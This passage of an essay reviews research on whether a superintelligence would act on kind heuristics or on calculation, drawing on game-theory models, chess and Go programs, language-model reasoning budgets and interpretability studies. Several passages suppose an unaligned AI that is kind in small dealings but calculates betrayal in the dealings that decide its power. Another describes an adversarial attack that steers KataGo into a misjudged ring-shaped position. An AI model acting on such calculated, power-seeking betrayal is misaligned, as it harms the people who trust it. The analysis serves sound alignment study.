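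An agent that knew this about itself could do better than follow the calculator blindly or ignore it. With these gains and losses, a betrayal is worthwhile on average only if the agent is right to be more than about 55 percent confident in it. If the agent can tell the calculator's strong conclusions from its weak ones, it can act on the strong ones and otherwise keep to the default. Effortless calculation then becomes useful again, but only because the agent is well calibrated, meaning its conclusions prove right as often as its confidence implies.

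A fast machine can run a noisy calculation a thousand times and average out the random errors, but it can't average out a mistake in its model of the other person, because every run uses the same model. To beat a good heuristic, it also needs better information about the people it deals with, a better model of how they react, and a reliable way to tell when that model fails. A superintelligence might well have all of these, but more computing power alone doesn't guarantee them.

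### When cooperation is the default and thinking is optional

The 1 percent in that example was arbitrary. Bear and Rand (2016) built a model in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* in which evolution sets both the default and the amount of thinking. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restate the model in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* and relax some of its assumptions.

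Agents meet in pairs and play one of two games. In a social dilemma, an agent can give up c to give its partner a larger benefit b, but it always does better for itself by keeping c. The other game, a coordination game, represents dealings with future consequences, where an agent that cheats may lose a friend or its reputation. Each agent gains b − c if both cooperate, and neither gains anything if either defects. A fraction p of meetings are coordination games.

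An agent can't tell the two games apart by intuition, so its intuitive response has to be the same in both. It can tell them apart by deliberating, but this reduces its payoff by an amount that varies at random from one meeting to the next, between zero and a maximum, d. Each agent has a threshold, T, the largest reduction it will accept in order to deliberate.

In this model, if coordination games are rare, selection produces agents that defect by intuition and never deliberate. If coordination games are common enough, it produces agents that cooperate by intuition but switch to defection when they deliberate in a social dilemma. With b = 4 and c = 1, selection starts to favor the second kind when about 30 percent of meetings are coordination games. This threshold can't be lower than c/b, which here is 25 percent.

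Deliberating changes the cooperative agent's behavior only in social dilemmas, which make up 1 − p of its meetings, and saves it c in each. Its threshold T is therefore the expected saving, c(1 − p). The payoff it gives up to deliberate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and d, so the agent deliberates with probability T/d and cooperates in a social dilemma with probability 1 − c(1 − p)/d.

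As thinking takes less effort (d falls), the agent cooperates less in social dilemmas. With c = 1 and p = 0.6, T is 0.4. When d is 1, the agent deliberates 40 percent of the time and cooperates in 60 percent of social dilemmas. When d is 0.5, it cooperates in 20 percent of them. Once d reaches 0.4, it always deliberates and never cooperates in a social dilemma, even though thinking still takes some effort. It cooperates in every coordination game at all these values of d.

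This is a simple example of the replacement argument. The agent was indiscriminately kind only because thinking took a lot of resources, and when thinking takes few, it helps others only when it benefits from doing so. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, however.

Because the agents' success depends only on their own payoffs, defecting is the best choice whenever nobody can punish it, and deliberation finds that choice. An agent that also gave some weight, w, to its partner's gain would still cooperate in a social dilemma, even if deliberation took no effort, whenever w × b is greater than c, where b is the partner's gain and c is what the agent gives up. With b = 4 and c = 1, any weight above a quarter is enough. Selection in the model would remove such an agent, because it gives up c and gets nothing back. The conclusion therefore depends on a process that keeps rewarding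 agents for their own payoff after they have learned to deliberate with little effort, which is the same requirement that Christiano identified in Yudkowsky's account of kindness.

Deliberation in the original model never makes a mistake, either. Bear and colleagues let it sometimes misidentify the game. A deliberating agent may then defect in a coordination game and lose b − c, which is 3 in their example, while defecting in a social dilemma saves it only 1. Suppose 80 percent of meetings are coordination games (p = 0.8) and deliberation is right 90 percent of the time. Per meeting, deliberating saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 in social dilemmas and loses 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.24 in coordination games. The best threshold is then zero, and the agent cooperates with everyone without ever deliberating, however little effort deliberation takes. Deliberation would have to be right more than about 92 percent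 of the time to be worthwhile. If 97 percent of meetings were coordination games, it would have to be right about 99 percent of the time.

Bear and colleagues also consider agents whose intuition can partly distinguish social dilemmas from coordination games. If its impressions are right three times in four, an agent could defect whenever a meeting feels like a social dilemma. But when more than half of all meetings are coordination games, this loses more than it saves, because each wrongful defection loses three times as much as each correct one saves. Selection can then favour agents that ignore these impressions and cooperate anyway. When coordination games are less common, it can favour agents that defect on their impressions. These agents still deliberate when it takes little enough effort, which can make them kinder, because they sometimes discover that a meeting they had taken for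 a social dilemma is a coordination game.

Bear and Rand also assume that the effort required to think follows a uniform distribution, with every value up to the maximum equally likely. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) challenges the finding that evolution never favours agents who defect by default but cooperate after thinking. Such agents can evolve under other distributions, and in that case making thinking easier would make a population more cooperative.

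The evidence on whether deliberation makes people less cooperative is mixed. Bear and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 67 experiments in which researchers pushed participants towards intuition or deliberation. Deliberation reduced cooperation in social dilemmas and made no difference where cooperating could benefit the participant, as the model predicts. But *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports that people cooperated less when they had less capacity to think, which suggests that some kindness takes effort. These experiments compare hurried or distracted people with people thinking normally, a difference far smaller than the gap between a human and a superintelligence.

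The fraction p may matter more to the argument about AI than how much effort thinking takes. Most dealings between human equals have a future, but p would be close to zero for an AI so powerful that nobody could punish or reward it. In the model, the agents that do best under those conditions defect by intuition and never stop to think, so they still use a heuristic but are not kind.

### Which human limits would a machine have?

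Griffiths attributes the character of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. Machines escape some of these limits more than others, so the cost term in the formula shrinks more for some kinds of decision than for others.

People have to learn everything they know from less than a million hours of experience. Griffiths points out that OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model, released in 2020, on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly what a person would say in over 5,000 years of nonstop talking. Someone who has known a few hundred people well has to generalize from them, and rough rules such as "return favours" are a sensible way to do it. A machine trained on the records of millions of lives could learn much finer rules. But Griffiths expects machine learning to look more like human learning when a system has to adapt quickly to one new user,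 because it has little data about that user however much it has read.

Limited computation is the constraint that machines most obviously escape, because engineers can add chips and a brain can't grow. The amount of computation a mind has affects how much it depends on subgoals. In *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023) simulate farm managers who look only one step ahead. Crowding on the farm grows faster and faster if nobody controls it, but the managers don't notice in time. They scored 0.069 on average without help, and 0.696 when told to get crowding down to zero before pursuing the final goal. The subgoal made up for the managers' lack of foresight, so a planner that could see the crowding coming wouldn't need it. Ana's rule, "never lose your neighbours' trust", makes up for limited foresight in the same way.

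Even so, a machine with more chips still has to limit how long it thinks, because the cost in the formula is an opportunity cost. If a machine has a thousand times Ana's computing power but also makes a thousand times as many decisions, it has no more computing power for each decision than she does. Any computing it uses on one decision could have gone to research or to another customer, and the company running it pays for that computing. The situation can also change while the machine thinks. A fast machine has time to spare when it competes with humans, but not when it competes with an equally fast rival.

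Machines escape the limits on communication only when they communicate with each other. Griffiths explains human language, teaching and institutions as ways around those limits. If ten thousand copies of an AI deal with ten thousand people, each copy can use the results from all the others, so the copies can improve a shared rule much faster than human customs improve.

### Nobody can be sure of finding the best heuristic

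The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues object to this approach. Theorists turned to heuristics because the exact solution was intractable, but finding the best heuristic can be intractable too. A mind that lacks the resources to work out the best action may also be unable to work out the best way of choosing one.

The objection is strong because, as Consul and colleagues accept, the value of a computation is generally intractable to calculate. It depends on all the further computations a mind might do afterwards. Earlier methods for deriving the best planning strategy took time that grew exponentially with the size of the problem, so researchers could use them only on very small puzzles.

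Lieder and Griffiths have a partial reply. On their account, no individual has to solve the problem, because evolution tries out variations over many generations and each learner refines them. But evolution and learning are physical processes too, and they don't make an intractable problem easy. Lieder and Griffiths accept this. They expect people's heuristics to be good but not perfect, and say that even a well-adapted mind may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics".

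Another reply is that approximation often works. One quick estimate of a computation's value assumes that the thinker will act immediately afterwards. This estimate is too low, because two facts together can change a decision when neither would alone. Another estimate is too high, because it assumes that the thinker will go on to learn everything. An existing method mixes such estimates and learns from practice how much weight to give each. Consul and colleagues made this method faster by copying the human habit of choosing a destination before planning the route. The strategies their program found beat existing planning algorithms, and people who were taught these strategies did better at planning up to eight steps ahead. The shortcut works when a problem divides neatly into a goal and a path, but many dealings between people do not divide this way.

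If the objection is right and nobody can be sure of finding the best heuristic, a superintelligence couldn't be sure either, so its rules would partly reflect where it started and how its developers trained it. It might keep a kind or an unkind default that a perfect analysis would reject, because it never did that analysis.

### Can a mind just pick the right amount of thought?

Eli Tyre suggested that a capable mind would judge the right level of approximation for each problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, found that people do something like this. They asked 161 people to move a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. In their theory, a planner chooses a simplified maze that leaves out some obstacles. The value of a simplification is the quality of the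 plan it produces, minus one unit for each obstacle it includes. The theory predicted which obstacles people noticed. In a further test with obstacles that lay far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it, the theory explained people's memories better than any of ten alternatives.

Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good simplification. Their definition depends on how well the resulting plan works in the real maze, with all its obstacles, so computing this exactly requires the full picture that the simplification was meant to avoid. There are also many simplifications to compare, since seven obstacles allow 128 combinations and each further obstacle doubles the number. A mind that calculated how much to approximate would soon need to decide how much to calculate about that, and at some point it must stop and use a learned cue.

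A weaker form of Tyre's suggestion survives, in which a quick cue sorts decisions into those that need thought and those that don't. Sorting can help a lot. Suppose the kind default errs in 1 percent of cases, as before, and a cue picks out 5 percent of cases that contain 80 percent of the default's mistakes. If the agent calculates perfectly in those cases, and each calculation uses resources worth 2, it loses an average of 0.1 per case to thinking and another 0.1 to the mistakes the cue missed. The total of 0.2 is the same as it would lose by calculating every case with a tenth of the resources. The cue also helps the calculator with a 1 percent error rate, even when its thinking uses no resources. Calculating only in the cases the cue picks out loses 0.13 per case, against 0.6 for calculating in every case, as long as the cases picked out are no harder than the rest.

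The best arrangement in this example is a mind that is kind by default in 95 percent of its dealings. The other 5 percent would tend to be the cases with the highest stakes, where calculation is worth more. If a mistake loses 50,000 instead of 50, perfect calculation gains 500 per case, far more than the 2 it uses up. An unaligned superintelligence that managed its thinking well could therefore be considerate in a million small dealings, purely because calculating wasn't worth the trouble, and calculate carefully in the few that decided how much power it would have. Its calculations would be less reliable in those few, which also involve rivals making their own plans and consequences that arrive late, but a rule learned from small dealings might fit them badly as well.

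## What do machines that already outplay people run on?

Calculating only the decisions that a quick cue picked out worked best in an invented example, but such examples prove little. Chess and Go offer better evidence. Programs have beaten the best humans at both games for years, and ratings measure the gap. Researchers can also turn off a program's search to see how well it plays on cached skill alone.

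Both games use Elo ratings, in which a player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points. A 200-point lead therefore means scoring about three points in four, and a 400-point lead about ten in eleven.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, calls search "direct optimization". A chess program does this when it builds a tree of possible continuations, picks the best move and throws the tree away. Amortized optimization produces cached computation by fitting a function to a large set of problems and good solutions. The function then goes straight from a problem to an answer.

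With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best possible action. An amortized optimizer given more computing power only gets closer to reproducing the solutions it learned from, even if those solutions were mediocre. Millidge thinks Yudkowsky pictures a superintelligence as a direct optimizer of unbounded power. Millidge expected the first AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's to be hybrids that rely mostly on amortization, because it saves so much computing, though he said he was highly uncertain.

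### A Go program with its search switched off

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. For each position, its neural network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. During a game, the program improves on these guesses with Monte Carlo tree search.

Each round of this search, called a simulation, starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position the program has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the line. At each step along the line, the program picks the move with the highest total of Q, the move's average so far, and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has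 tried it. A move the network rates at 40 percent starts with forty times the bonus of a move rated at 1 percent. After 39 visits to the favourite, the two bonuses are equal, and the search can turn to the unlikely move if the favourite's results have been poor.

The network's guesses matter because the search covers only a tiny part of the game. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, but an empty Go board has 361 points, so the first move and reply alone allow 129,960 combinations.

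In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network without search, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, so search added 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable for a gap that large. The network's rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, but well below the 3,739 of AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

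The program's strength also depended on the guesses that guided its search. Silver and colleagues kept the search the same and improved the network that supplied those guesses. A newer design added more than 600 points, and merging the network that proposes moves with the one that judges positions added about 600 more.

### A thousandth of the positions

DeepMind then adapted the method to chess and shogi, a related Japanese game, in a program called AlphaZero. In chess it played Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time, and so examined about one position for every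 10,000 that Stockfish did.

AlphaZero looked at far fewer positions than Stockfish, but it did not necessarily do less computing, because it ran a large neural network on every position and so used much more computing on each. It ran on special chips while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, which makes a fair comparison of the hardware difficult.

Stockfish had many heuristics too. It judged positions by features that strong players and programmers had chosen and weighted by hand. Its search skipped some lines of play using the alpha-beta rule, which on its own gives the same answer as a full search, and skipped many more by guessing. In null-move pruning, the program checks what would happen if it passed and let the opponent move twice in a row. If its position still looks very good after a shallow search, it skips the deep one. In late-move reductions, it searches moves far down its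 list of candidates less deeply, and looks deeper only if one does surprisingly well. These guesses are sometimes wrong. For example, null-move pruning can fail in endgames where passing would be better than any available move.

Later versions of Stockfish kept the alpha-beta search but added a small neural network to evaluate positions, as *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes. Few of the network's inputs change when a piece moves, so the program can update its evaluation quickly instead of recomputing it from scratch. In Stockfish 16, the network learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. The Stockfish project also searches for better rules, using thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

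The open-source program Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's method. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Even so, Leela has won some events against Stockfish since its developers adopted a new network design, including a knockout cup where it beat Stockfish in the final. Monroe and colleagues ran Leela's search with the new design and with an older network of about the same size, and the new one was more than 100 rating points stronger. Stockfish gained about 46 points from fourteen months of work between versions 16 and 17.

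So the best programs have kept their heuristics as computers got faster. They have also kept their search.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, DeepMind researchers Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far cached skill could go by itself. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in positions from 10 million human chess games. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,900 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the scores. Almost every new game reaches positions that nobody has played before, so the network could not rely on memorized positions.

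During a game, the network predicts a score for each legal move and the program picks the highest. This is strictly a one-move search, but the program never looks further ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level.

The same program scored only 2,299 in a tournament against other chess programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* for this reason. Online ratings run well above in-person ratings, and none of these networks has been tested at the slow pace of classical tournaments.

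Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. Monroe and colleagues later ran another, and fixed the 2024 transformer's rating at the same 2,299 as in the first to make the two sets of ratings roughly comparable.

| Program | Plays the network's first choice | Scores each legal move once | Runs 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
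| Leela, older network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| 2024 transformer | not tested | 2,299 | not tested |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2,374 | 2,466 | not tested |

Running 400 simulations raised the rating of Leela's older network by 440 Elo points compared with scoring each move once. Enlarging the 2024 transformer from 136 million to 270 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) added only 40 points.

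The Chessformer network's rating of 2,466 is the highest on this scale for play without deeper search. Its first-choice version uses about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the 2024 transformer. In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network further through self-play without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, give or take 8, and they warn that this gain is exaggerated because they picked the best of many attempts.

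Without search, the original network was less reliable the further away checkmate was. In positions where the player can force checkmate, it found every move of the solution in 99.9 percent of cases when mate was one move away, 92.6 percent at three moves, 77.2 percent at four and 58 percent at five. A program that searches solves these problems easily. When the network got a puzzle wrong, the right move was its second choice 71 percent of the time, so checking a couple of candidates would often be enough to correct the mistake.

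Another of their experiments shows that improving a network's cached judgments in one area can make its play worse overall. They trained a copy of the network on chess puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating in real games fell by 258 points.

### How search refills the cache

All these networks learned from search. The 2024 transformer learned from Stockfish's scores. AlphaZero, Leela and AlphaGo Zero learned from their own searches through expert iteration, a method in which a fast neural network learns from a slow tree search that serves as the expert. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the name, using the board game Hex.

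AlphaGo Zero started with random numbers in its network and played itself, searching before each move. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The program runs 1,600 simulations, finds that the first move leads to bad positions, and tries the three moves 300, 1,200 and 100 times, or about 19, 75 and 6 percent of the total. These percentages usually favour better moves than the network's original probabilities did, so the network is trained to match them.

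Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if it lost, and v is the network's forecast of that result. The search's share for each move is π, the network's probability for it is p, and the sum runs over all the moves. In the example, the middle term starts at about 1.13 and would fall to its minimum, about 0.70, if the network matched the search exactly. Next time, the network proposes the second move immediately. The search starts from that better guess and finds something better still, and the network is then trained on that result.

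*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that search alone learns nothing that carries over to other positions. A change to the network, however, affects its play in every similar position. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The version with an Elo rating of 5,185 trained for forty days and played 29 million games.

Expert iteration also weakens Millidge's point that extra computing only brings an amortized system closer to its data. One reader of his post objected that a system can use the extra computing to generate more experience. AlphaGo Zero did this, and its training data improved because its search improved.

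Yudkowsky and Soares expect explicit reasoning to take over jobs that heuristics once did. In these games, though, more computing produced better heuristics, along with a search that depended on them. But heuristics need not be kind. AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded only winning, so it learned heuristics for winning. A machine that learned to deal with people in the same way, with a score that left out their welfare, could be ruthless without calculating in the moment, because training would have built ruthlessness into its heuristics.

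### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, combines a network with search as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and played against a copy that did not learn from its defeats. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

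The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by leading it into one kind of position. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds it. KataGo has still not protected the group when the attacker is one move from capturing it.

Without search, the Go program KataGo lost all 1,048 test games to an opponent that an amateur can beat. With 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 95.7 percent. A nearly identical version with 10 million simulations per move, about 2,400 times as much search, lost 72 percent. Human experts learned that opponent's strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

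Search helps so little because it relies on the network it is supposed to correct. The network proposes the moves to examine and evaluates the positions at the end of each line. If it rates rings as safe when they aren't, thousands of simulations will mostly repeat the error. Likewise, rerunning the noisy calculator in the betrayal example could not correct a mistake in its model of the other person.

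Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start a small share of the program's training games from positions like those in the attack. After this training, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But a retrained attacker won 65 percent of games against the version from the end of 2023, with KataGo running 4,096 simulations. Another won 56 percent against the version from May 2024, even at 65,536 simulations. A third won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations with a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

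Tseng and colleagues also spent nine rounds training a defender against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the new defender. The last defender still lost 42 percent of its games to the last attacker at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, won 81 percent of its games at 512 simulations, but it did worse when the defender searched more. Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

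The defences made attacks harder, and extra search protected the defended programs better than it had protected the original. But nine rounds of training failed to teach a superhuman program how to avoid the ring trick, something people can explain to a novice in a few minutes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

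An opponent can steer a game towards those positions, and people trying to outwit a calculating machine could likewise steer it towards situations it misjudges. Such blind spots ought to be easy to avoid in Go, because the rules never change and both players see the whole board. Millidge notes that direct optimization works much less well when there are very many possible actions, random events and hidden facts, and Ana faces all of these on her own street.

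### How much should a language model think?

When a language model answers a question immediately, it reuses computation done during training. A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps first, which Millidge regards as a very basic form of direct optimization. The steps let it try an approach, find a problem and switch to another before giving its answer.

Since 2025, the main developers have let customers choose how much of this thinking to buy. OpenAI's developer tools offer levels of reasoning effort such as low, medium and high, and Anthropic let customers limit the number of tokens Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use for thinking. Developers have also automated the choice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, can decide for itself when to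 think at length.

Developers generally charge for reasoning tokens at the same rate as for the answer. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token reply, the output costs 31 times as much as the reply alone, and the user waits longer. The theory of resource-rational decisions includes a cost for thinking, and a company that answers millions of questions a day pays that cost in money.

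One training method puts that term directly into the model's reward. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe how De Sabbata and colleagues did this in 2024. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

log P(right answer, given the question and the reasoning) − log P(right answer, given the question alone) − γ × length

where γ is the charge for each token. Suppose γ is 0.001. If reasoning raises the model's chance of giving the right answer from 20 to 80 percent, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms, so the reasoning is worthwhile if it takes fewer than about 1,390 tokens. If it raises the chance from 95 to 99 percent, the gain is only 0.04, and anything over 41 tokens is a waste. Models that De Sabbata and colleagues trained this way learned to write short reasoning for easy problems and long reasoning for hard ones.

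This is what the theory recommends, but training rewarded the models for doing it, so it isn't evidence that models would ration their thinking without such a reward. With the effort settings, the customer decides how much the model thinks. The router is more like the learned cue that separates decisions that need thought from those that don't.

Other results fit the theory less well. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that models which start with a poor approach seldom recover by thinking further, and lose nearly 20 percent in accuracy. A system that rationed its thinking well would notice the mistake early and start again. Oh and Gobet also complain that many systems for checking and revising answers begin writing without first judging how hard the problem is. They propose adding that step but have not tested it.

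Chess suggests that thinking at length also needs good cached judgement. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition standard in chess by reasoning in words, though newer models may have done so. The 2024 transformer played much better than most human players without reasoning in words.

Training can build the results of search into a language model, much as it did for AlphaGo Zero. Another reader of Millidge's post compared two ways of getting good answers from a model. A developer can have it write many answers, score them and keep the best, which takes a lot of computing for every question, or use the scores to train the model to give a good answer on the first attempt. If an answer that good used to turn up once in sixteen tries, the training saves fifteen of every sixteen attempts.

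De Sabbata's formula also leaves out the stakes, which the theory includes. The gain depends on how much the reasoning improves the chance of a right answer, whether the question comes from a pub quiz or a hospital. A resource-rational mind would think longer about the patient, because a mistake there matters more. A model that learned only from this reward would decide how long to think based on difficulty and ignore the stakes, unless somebody turned up its effort setting.

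## Are trained neural networks bundles of heuristics?

A language model that answers without writing out its reasoning has no separate search program like AlphaGo Zero's. Each token comes from a single pass through a neural network, and training, rather than a programmer, produced the procedure the network follows. That procedure may be a large collection of quick rules. But training could also have produced a network that searches internally, working out the consequences of several options within one pass. Such a model could calculate, without writing anything down, whether a betrayal would be advantageous.

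Researchers look for this by examining the activity inside trained networks. Most of the networks described here are transformers, which process their input in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between positions, such as words in a sentence or squares on a chessboard. Neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern, then process the copied information. Researchers mostly rely on four kinds of test.

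| Test | What researchers do | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple formula to read something, such as a future move, from the network's internal activity | The information is there | Whether the network uses it |
| Patching | Replace one piece of internal activity with the same piece from a run on a slightly different input | That piece affects the answer | How the network uses it |
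| Knockout | Set some neurons or connections to zero, or to their average | The network relies on them | Whether it could do the job another way |
| New task | Retrain the network briefly on a related task and watch how it generalizes | What its training prepared it to learn | What happens inside it |

### Arithmetic from partial clues

Children learn to subtract column by column, with borrowing, and the method works for numbers of any length. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether language models learn anything similar. It studied four models, chiefly Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =" whose answer is a single token.

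Patching identified a few attention heads that copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network that turn them into an answer. These parts accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough to get the answers right.

Each of these neurons applies a crude rule. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons into types like these.

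Crude heuristics can combine to give an exact answer. For example, one neuron might boost answers from 150 to 180, another answers from 120 to 160, a third answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and a fourth answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Many numbers meet each condition, but only 158 meets all four.

By switching off neurons, Nikankin and colleagues confirmed that the model relies on such clues. When they switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other problems. Some accuracy remained partly because other types of neuron still pointed to the right answer. In Pythia, another of the four models, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The same was true at the earliest stage of training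 at which Pythia was good at arithmetic, so the clues had not replaced an earlier method.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They chose the categories themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't find natural. Llama 3 also processes 226 as one token instead of separate digits, which makes the schoolbook method hard to learn. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

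The same problem can be easier for a model in one form than in another. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gets 75 percent of multiplications right in symbols, 97 percent as Python code and 65 percent as word problems. In that model and two smaller ones, the researchers found a small set of neurons that matter in all three forms. They then took problems that a model solved in one form but failed in another, and copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

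This result shows that the shared neurons largely determine the answer whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because late in the network these neurons already carry the answer, so copying their activity partly copies the answer itself. Only 31 percent of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same types in all three forms, although their types overlapped much more than chance would explain. Still, the heuristics apply in all three forms, so they are more general than a memorized list of sums.

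### Planets, ellipses and forces

Johannes Kepler and Isaac Newton were both right about the planets, but in different ways. Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicts its position very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to falling apples, tides and other problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

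In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn the forces behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. When they briefly retrained it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor.

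To find out what law the network's predictions implied, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, it gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and not on distance. When the program was instead given predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were good enough to find it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate heuristics that don't generalize.

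They found something similar in networks trained on records of the board game Othello. These networks proposed legal moves nearly every time. But when Vafa and colleagues retrained one to draw the board, it often drew a board with pieces in the wrong places but exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

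A bundle of heuristics can therefore be very accurate at the task it was trained for, and a high score on that task is not evidence of a general method. Similarly, a model could treat people well in every familiar situation by using rules that give strange results in a new one.

However, a network's design can affect what it learns. The orbit network received positions as tokens, with 7,000 possible values for each coordinate, and began training with no information about which values were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it never learned an accurate map of space. They trained new networks on a simpler version of the problem, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates, and varied how many past positions each network received.

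When a network was given only two positions, a probe could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, and the shape of the ellipse less well. When a network was given 100 positions, the results were reversed. Liu and colleagues infer that the first kind of network calculates forces, as Newton did, and the second fits a curve to the whole path, as Kepler did. Probes alone can't prove this, because they show only that the information is present.

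The networks with access to 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors. If Liu and colleagues are right, the networks with more information relied less on calculating each step from its causes. Networks learn whatever method works best for the task and the information they have, and extra capacity doesn't always lead them to calculate step by step.

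### A network that found a general method

Some networks do learn general methods. The best-known example involves modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, showing it only some of the possible pairs. It first memorized those pairs and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get the rest right too.

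When they examined the network, they found that it treated each number as an angle. On an ordinary clock face, nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. A network can't easily add angles directly, but it can multiply their sines and cosines and use the school identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

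The network did this with several sizes of angle at once and gave the answer that fit all of them. The method works for every pair, and no list of special cases was left.

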